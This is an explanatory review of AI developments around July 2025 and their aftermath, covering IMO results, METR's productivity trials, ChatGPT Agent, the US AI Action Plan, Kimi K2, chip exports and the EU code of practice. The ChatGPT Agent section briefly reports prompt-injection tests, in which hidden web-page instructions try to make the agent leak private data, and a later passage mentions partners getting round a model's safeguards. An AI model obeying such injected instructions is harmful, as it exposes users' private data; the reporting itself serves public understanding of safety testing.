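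Mowshowitz found the gold medals surprising but "not that big a deal" in themselves. He thought the methods were a very big deal if the companies had described them accurately, though much of the description rested only on OpenAI's claims. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that nobody outside the company had seen direct evidence that the new model was more general than DeepMind's 2024 system. Mowshowitz conceded that OpenAI had misled people before, but he thought it was unlikely to be doing so here, because people would soon have found out when later models failed to deliver.

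Forecasts made before the contest support his view that the result came early. In one series of predictions, the median date for the first AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Traders on prediction markets still thought it unlikely in 2025. In a public disagreement in early 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave less than an 8 per cent chance of a gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 per cent. Christiano had written that an AI win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, though he planned a smaller change if the AI won without solving the hardest problem, as it did.

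Epoch AI raised the most specific objection. Its researcher Greg Burnham had warned before the contest that AI could win a medal on an easy set of problems without showing anything new. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that this had happened, because the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already do, and the sixth was much harder than any it had ever solved. That weakens the medal as a measure of progress. It does less to undermine Mowshowitz's argument, which was about models writing whole proofs in ordinary language. Burnham himself had not expected language models to manage that so soon.

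Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, pointed out that a team of students would score far higher if it had several days, if its members could work together, or if its leader submitted only the best of six attempts. He therefore refused to comment on any AI result unless the company had disclosed its method in advance. Mowshowitz called the objections valid but thought they mattered mainly for comparing one AI system with another. He wrote that almost any ordinary student given most of those advantages would still usually score zero.

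People also disagreed about whether OpenAI had announced its result too early. It did so on Saturday 19 July, after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. The companies that had cooperated with the IMO had agreed to wait longer, to keep attention on the students. Google announced its result on the following Monday, once it had permission. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the one IMO board member he had consulted asked only that OpenAI wait until after the ceremony. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had broken no promise but had failed to honour the contest properly, and had given up the chance of official verification. He held back his own post until Google had announced.

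Many mathematicians doubted in July 2025 that AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would carry over to research. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that when he arrived at university with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help research mathematicians. Daniel Litt, another mathematician, called the result immensely impressive, but asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." Mowshowitz found this caution fair, but AI had just gone from problems that take a strong human ten minutes to ones that take a hundred, and he saw no reason for that progression to stop.

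In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the problem Litt had named, with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language of the kind DeepMind had used in 2024. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz quoted him in *Claude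 and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December DeepMind's agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). On FrontierMath, where Grok 4 had scored 12 to 14 per cent, models had reached 94 per cent by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

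These proofs show that machines can help with mathematics that requires a deep understanding of modern research. Buzzard had called this a big open question. Epoch AI may still have been right that the five problems of 2025 were poor evidence of this ability.

### The trial that found a slowdown

While the models were doing well on hard problems, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI helped people at work. Its study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 programmers who maintain large, well-known open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

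Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. If it was, the programmer could use any AI tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. AI was allowed for 136 of the 246 tasks.

One task was to fix a code library's function for splitting text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function treated the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The programmer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. Because of the coin flip, the programmer had to work without AI. The fix took 24 minutes and needed no further work after another developer reviewed it.

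That task alone can't show how AI affected the time it took, since nobody did it both with and without AI. The trial therefore compares averages, using S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without) − 1. A result of −25 per cent would have matched this programmer's forecast. Simple averages gave a slowdown of 34 per cent, but by chance the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own estimates. After correcting for that, Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI allowed.

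The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and after finishing they believed the saving had been 20 per cent. Specialists in economics had predicted 39 per cent, and specialists in machine learning 38 per cent. The programmers' estimates of how long tasks would take matched the actual times fairly well, which suggests that they misjudged AI's effect on their speed rather than the tasks themselves.

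Screen recordings showed that, with AI allowed, programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They were free to stop using AI, but people who think a tool is saving them time have no reason to stop, and some also found the work less tiring with AI.

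Mowshowitz praised METR for publishing a result that its staff had not expected, and warned that AI sceptics would quote it misleadingly. He considered the setting close to a worst case for AI. The programmers knew their code intimately, while the AI lacked their background knowledge and had to meet unusually high standards. The programmers had divided their work into short tasks before learning whether they could use AI, so they couldn't plan around its strengths. They were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to hurry. Models better than 3.7 Sonnet were also already available.

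He was also "somewhat convinced" by Emmett Shear, a technology executive who argued that the trial had measured people learning an unfamiliar tool. Shear said only one of the 16 programmers had used Cursor for more than a week. METR's data count against this explanation, because programmers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Mowshowitz acknowledged the lack of improvement and said the question could still go either way. He still believed AI greatly helped most programmers, and asked for a repeat of the trial with people who had used the tools full-time for some weeks.

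Becker and colleagues stated similar limits, writing that the result was compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better AI might speed up even these programmers. In a later piece on its communications, METR (2025) wrote that it had considered emphasising the gap between expectation and reality rather than the slowdown itself. That gap is probably the more lasting result, since it doesn't depend on which model people used. It is a reason to distrust unmeasured claims that AI makes people faster, including Mowshowitz's belief about most programmers.

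METR began repeating the trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect on time taken.

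METR called the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part in the study, which had cut its pay to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. AI probably helps most with the missing people and tasks, so the true time saving was likely larger than METR measured. METR thought programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but couldn't tell by how much. Mowshowitz had wanted the study repeated and expected a different result because people had come to rely on the tools, but that reliance also made the repeat difficult to run.

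### ChatGPT Agent

On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could carry out tasks on its own computer as well as answer questions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes it as a combination of two earlier products, one that clicked and typed on websites and one that researched and wrote reports. It could also run code and read a user's email or calendar if the user connected them. OpenAI suggested asking it to plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients, or to study three competitors and prepare slides.

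ChatGPT Agent scored 41.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. When it made up to eight attempts and submitted the one it was most confident in, it scored 44.4 per cent, the same as Grok 4 Heavy. On a test of editing real spreadsheets it scored 45.5 per cent, more than twice the score of Microsoft's Copilot in Excel but well below the human score of 71.3 per cent.

Mowshowitz called it a substantial upgrade that he couldn't find much use for. In his one serious attempt, he asked it to fix formatting problems across publishing platforms, and it failed every time and added stray elements. It was slow and took convoluted routes. Other people had better results. One user saved $80 by having it compare prices and fill a shopping basket, and another said it was like a reasonably good intern. Mowshowitz admitted that his trouble was partly due to his own lack of skill or imagination, and noted that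 hardly anyone was treating the launch as news. OpenAI now labels its launch post "outdated" and directs readers to newer products.

He paid more attention to the safety decision. OpenAI's internal rules set a "High" threshold for biological danger, which a model crosses if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company had no definitive evidence that the agent had crossed this threshold but would treat it as if it had. Earlier models had come close, and small improvements could add up to a dangerous one.

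On many of the tests, the agent did about as well as o3, OpenAI's existing reasoning model, but it did better where it had to gather information from many sources. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave it ten hard questions of that kind, and it answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. Other experts found that it could save trained researchers a lot of time, but that beginners would still need laboratory skill. They also found that some of its errors could set back even people with some experience by months.

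OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests, constantly ran automatic monitors on its conversations and set up procedures for acting against users who tried to misuse it. British and American government institutes tested the biological safeguards. To prevent everyday mistakes, the agent asked permission before buying something or sending an email, and it paused if the user stopped watching while it was logged into a sensitive account. The weakest results concerned prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. In one set of tests, the model resisted 67 per cent of attempts to make it fetch and leak private data, compared with 75 per cent for an earlier OpenAI agent. Those figures don't include the effect of the additional filters around the model.

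Mowshowitz thought the decision on biology was exactly right, because a company should add safeguards once it might need them, and waiting for proof would be too late. Anthropic had already taken a similar step, and he hoped the rest of the industry would notice. xAI had released Grok 4 eight days earlier with no system card. *Risky Business*, an assessment by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also praised the precaution and the outside testing, but left open whether the safeguards would prevent misuse. That question mattered more now that OpenAI could no longer rely on the model being too weak to help an attacker.

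OpenAI made the same decision for its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025, citing ChatGPT Agent as the precedent. By May 2026 it had extended the classification to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first Instant model it treated as High for both biology and cybersecurity.

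## How did he judge the White House AI Action Plan, the EU code and China's open models?

On 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of 103 recommendations for federal agencies. Mowshowitz had feared that it would do more harm than good, but he liked most of it apart from its language about winning a race. He was much harsher about the administration's decision that month to let Nvidia sell AI chips to China again, which he thought gave away America's main advantage in that race. He admired Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, but didn't think it showed that China had caught up. He also praised a new European code of practice, which was far more demanding of AI companies than the American plan.

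### What the Action Plan asks for

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with the statement that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The full text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is almost entirely instructions to government agencies and puts no general safety duties on AI developers.

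Trump signed three executive orders the same day. One speeds up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power and offers them loans, grants and tax incentives, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Another promotes American AI exports. The third, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), restricts which language models federal agencies may buy.

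In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Mowshowitz went through the proposals one by one. He was pleasantly surprised by the research section, which acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It gives DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on controlling AI systems and on making them harder to attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, would work with developers to test leading models for risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz called this excellent, but asked how the government would make sure the tests happened before release and what it would do if it found something, which the plan doesn't settle.

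He considered biological attack the biggest practical danger in the near term. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to order custom DNA from commercial suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers. The government would enforce this instead of relying on voluntary assurances. He found the measures very helpful but nowhere near enough.

He also liked the export-control proposals. The Commerce Department would explore using features in advanced chips to check which country they are in. It would also write new controls on components of chipmaking machines, since existing rules mainly cover complete systems. He also singled out a proposal for agreements that would give the military priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency.

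On data centres, he supported lighter environmental review and the use of federal land, but objected that the plan left out solar power, wind power and skilled immigration. It promotes geothermal energy, nuclear fission and fusion, but he expected the country to depend on solar power for some time. It also proposes training schemes for the workers needed to build the infrastructure, which he thought rarely succeed. He accepted that the people who wrote the plan had no power to change policy on renewable energy or immigration.

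The plan's section on open models leaves developers free to decide whether to release their weights. It would also help academics and start-ups get computing power, partly by developing a market where they could buy it without a long contract, and Mowshowitz approved of this. He disagreed with encouraging small businesses to adopt open models if that meant choosing them over closed ones. He thought closed models would serve most of them better, and that a business that gave up OpenAI or Anthropic might later move to a Chinese model, because China competes best in open ones. He also said nobody can keep an open model "founded on American values", as the plan wants, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it.

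Two provisions worried him more. Under the first, agencies are to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI-related money, though states may still pass "prudent laws". He would have welcomed its use against rules on algorithmic discrimination or obstacles to building power lines, but not against safety laws such as New York's proposed RAISE Act. At the launch Trump said "you can't have one state holding you up", which made Mowshowitz suspect the administration still wanted the moratorium the Senate had just defeated.

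The second provision limits federal purchases to models free of "top-down ideological bias". Mowshowitz feared that the White House would enforce its own idea of neutrality. He argued that most models lean mildly to the centre-left because they all learn from the same internet, so a ban on interference would leave them there. The executive order reassured him because it applies only to government purchases, and a company can satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as its system prompt. He expected it to change nothing in practice. He was more concerned a week later, after the head of the Federal Communications Commission reportedly announced a "bias monitor" for the broadcaster CBS.

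### Good proposals, bad rhetoric

Mowshowitz called the AI Action Plan "pretty good" relative to what he thought this administration might approve. It pleased both people who fear AI and people who want to build it as fast as possible. He thought this was partly because the first group cares about actions and the second about tone. The two groups also agree on many of the next steps, including more electricity, more testing and wider use of AI. He also credited the plan's writers, who included Dean Ball, with knowing what they were doing.

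The plan never mentions artificial general intelligence, superintelligence or the possibility of humans losing control of AI. Mowshowitz believed the people who wrote it were preparing for these things as well as they could without naming them. *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, supported the focus on competitiveness but warned that this omission left the country vulnerable to machines that might one day outthink their creators and act against them. Democrats in Congress objected to the pressure on states and the lack of federal rules to replace the state ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) called the plan "a giant leap in the right direction" and welcomed the removal of regulatory barriers.

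Mowshowitz moved partly toward the critics in *The Week in AI Governance*, his post of 1 August. He still supported the proposals, but he called the rhetoric terrible and worried that officials would take praise for the details as praise for the whole approach. He wrote that the proposals did not make a future agreement with China harder, but that talk of a race America must win did, and that such talk also pushed China to race. He cited a RAND working paper which found that the two countries could verify limits on AI if researchers first did a lot of work on the methods.

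China published its own plan on 26 July. Mowshowitz found it vague, with an almost empty section on safety, though at least it didn't frame AI as a race. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the plan showed that China wanted the public sector to lead. Mowshowitz replied that the passage was about governments using AI in public services, which the American plan also calls for. The difference, he said, was that China's version also called for regular safety audits, and he asked whether Kratsios thought America had been right to leave those out.

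### What agencies had carried out a year later

The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, checked all 103 recommendations against the public record up to 27 August 2026. Its *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts seven as complete, 54 as partly carried out and nine as in progress. It could not verify the other 33. "Complete" is a modest standard, because it means an agency produced the document, programme or other administrative output the plan asked for.

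CAISI has tested models, as Mowshowitz hoped. It published evaluations of two Chinese systems, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with its British counterpart on a preliminary study of a third, Kimi K3. On biosecurity, the Wilson Center found no new enforcement mechanism, and a 2024 framework still relies on suppliers' attestations. The government had picked sites for data centres on federal land and put two projects through its faster permit process, but the audit found no completed data centres it could credit to the plan. The export programme had attracted 78 applications, but the Commerce Department had not publicly named any winners.

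The administration put more pressure on states than the plan's wording called for. The executive order of December 2025 also tied federal grants to a review of state AI laws, and the Justice Department set up its task force in January. So the administration acted on the provision Mowshowitz had most feared, but did not put into effect the DNA-screening rule he had wanted strengthened.

In June 2026 the government partly answered his question about what it would do with a worrying model. After Anthropic's partners found ways around the safeguards on one of the company's models, the administration used an export control to temporarily restrict foreigners' access to it. The 2025 plan contained no such step. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, reported that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had departed from the plan and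 unsettled the market.

### Kimi K2

Mowshowitz's worry about small businesses and Chinese models was timely because Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up with about 200 staff, had released Kimi K2 less than two weeks before the plan came out. The model has a trillion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's best-known models.

K2 can be cheap to run at that size because it is a mixture of experts. Its designers split much of the network into separate blocks, called experts. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, a small component called a router scores the experts and sends the token through only a few of them. K2 uses about 32 billion parameters per token, or 3.2 per cent of the total. The computer must still store the whole model, but it does only about a thirtieth of the calculation that using every parameter would take. Moonshot charged $2.50 per million tokens of output.

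Anyone could download K2 under a lightly modified version of the permissive MIT licence. Willison's collection *13 posts tagged "kimi"* (2026) quotes the added condition, which requires a company to display "Kimi K2" prominently if its product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month.

Moonshot reported that K2 had the best scores of any open model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and on two tests of using software tools. K2 also came first on benchmarks of creative writing and emotional understanding, ahead of OpenAI's o3. It did badly on a test of how often models make things up, and even worse on a game of social skill.

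In *Kimi K2*, Mowshowitz called the model plausibly the best available for creative writing. Users' reports mostly agreed with its benchmark scores, which mattered to him because he generally distrusted benchmarks from companies outside the top three. Users praised its wide vocabulary and its use of specific names and places where other models stay vague. He hadn't had time to use it himself, and he suspected that some of its appeal was novelty, since readers had grown tired of American models that all sound alike and might in time tire of K2's habits too.

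He warned against concluding that a country has caught up because its new model is the best at something. K2 was not the best model overall, and it lacked the step-by-step reasoning that the leading models use on hard problems. He told readers that a reasoning version would obviously follow and that they should not panic as investors had over DeepSeek in January. One commentator asked why none of the dozens of Western companies that could have built K2 had done so. Mowshowitz guessed that a cheap open model brings a Chinese team national prestige and official encouragement, while American engineers with the same skills can make more money doing something else.

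The reasoning version of K2 came in November 2025, and Willison's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a successor that could also read images. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and released its weights later that month. Willison's *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026) reports that, by Moonshot's own figures, K3 mostly beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but lost to the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A year after K2, Chinese models were therefore still behind the best American ones, but close enough that the free Chinese models competed with paid American products.

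### Selling H20 chips to China

Moonshot had built K2 on a modest computing budget. Mowshowitz thought access to computing power was America's most important advantage over China. In mid-July the administration said it would let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, an AI chip designed to fit within American export rules, after halting the sales in April. In *AI #125* he called the reversal a very large unforced error.

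His main argument was that Nvidia could sell more chips in the West than it could make, so each one made for China was one fewer for American companies. The H20 was also a strong chip. One commentator he quoted said it was 20 per cent better than the H100 at running trained models. The H100 was a leading Nvidia chip that China could not legally buy. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the Chinese military would not rely on American chips. A researcher replied that his team had gone through 66,000 of the military's purchase records and found that the military overwhelmingly used Nvidia chips.

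Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave two justifications. The first was that America should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", the combination of chips and software that AI runs on. Mowshowitz answered that this would mean selling enough to meet China's needs, which would give up the advantage. He said it also wouldn't hold back China's own chipmakers, who already had all the government money and domestic customers they could use. And he denied that the stack made it hard for anyone to switch, because almost any model can run on almost any advanced chip after an hour's work.

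That last claim is too strong. In his 1 August post he quoted an Epoch AI analysis that lists software and manufacturing among the obstacles facing Chinese chips, so developers do have some reason to stay with Nvidia. The same analysis better supports his argument about supply, since China was short of chips whatever software its developers preferred. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally.

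Lutnick's second justification was that the US had traded the chips for access to Chinese rare earths, metals that many industries need. Mowshowitz took this more seriously. He thought a limited sale might be defensible if China really had that much leverage, though it would also mean admitting that earlier trade-war decisions had gone badly. But he thought a lasting right to sell a newer chip would be catastrophic either way.

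Early reports said Nvidia would sell only its existing stock of H20 chips. By the end of July it had ordered 300,000 more, which removed the excuse that the chips already existed and would otherwise go to waste. The Action Plan, published in between, describes denying advanced computing to adversaries as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". Kratsios said the real weakness in export controls was enforcement, not the rules. Mowshowitz agreed about enforcement and asked why, in that case, the government was waiving the rules.

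In August 2025 the administration agreed to license H20 sales for 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chips, and Nvidia sold few. This counts against Lutnick's theory, since a government that foresaw the dependence could refuse the chips. The low sales also meant that the H20 helped China less than Mowshowitz had feared. In December Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, for a 25 per cent share, which was closer to the outcome Mowshowitz had called catastrophic. The Wilson Center nevertheless found in August 2026 that the administration had not yet made major changes to President Biden's export controls.

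### The European code of practice

Kratsios presented the American plan as an alternative to Europe's approach of regulating first. The EU had adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July, explains how companies can show they meet those duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline do not get the legal certainty it offers, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

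Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every company that provides a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, covers only the most advanced models. It names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to manage these risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents. It also has to give qualified outside researchers access for testing, including to versions of the model without its usual safeguards. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes the chapter as focused on outcomes, so companies have some freedom in how they meet it. They could use that freedom to improve on the standard methods, but it also gives careless companies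 more room to argue that they have done enough.

Mowshowitz called the code "surprisingly excellent" in *AI #125* and thought it "might have actually useful teeth". Anthropic already did much of what the safety chapter required, and Google and OpenAI did somewhat less. All three would have to do more, and their voluntary promises would become enforceable. The list of risks includes loss of control, the danger he cares about most, which the American plan leaves out. His discussion was brief, though, and drew mainly on other people's summaries, including an endorsement from Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had helped write the safety chapter.

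Mistral, the leading French AI company, said early on that it would sign the EU code and called the rules "manageable". Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* pointed out that this made it harder for much larger companies to object. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories.

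xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules were "clearly over-reach", in a statement quoted in LatestLY's *Elon Musk's xAI Signs EU AI Act's Code of Practice on Safety* (2025). Mowshowitz thought the safety chapter was by far the most important and was content with this, provided xAI took it seriously. Given its record with Grok that month, this was a large condition. He was unimpressed by the complaint that the rest was unworkable, since xAI's main rivals had found it workable.

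Meta refused to sign any of the EU code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Mowshowitz called Meta a rogue that once again cared nothing about safety, and asked what everyone else was going to do about it.

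Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt Meta from the Act, but for the first year the European Commission could not punish anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. In April, AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026) listed that August as the start of enforcement. Under the Act, the Commission can now demand documents, test models itself and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale in Europe before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.
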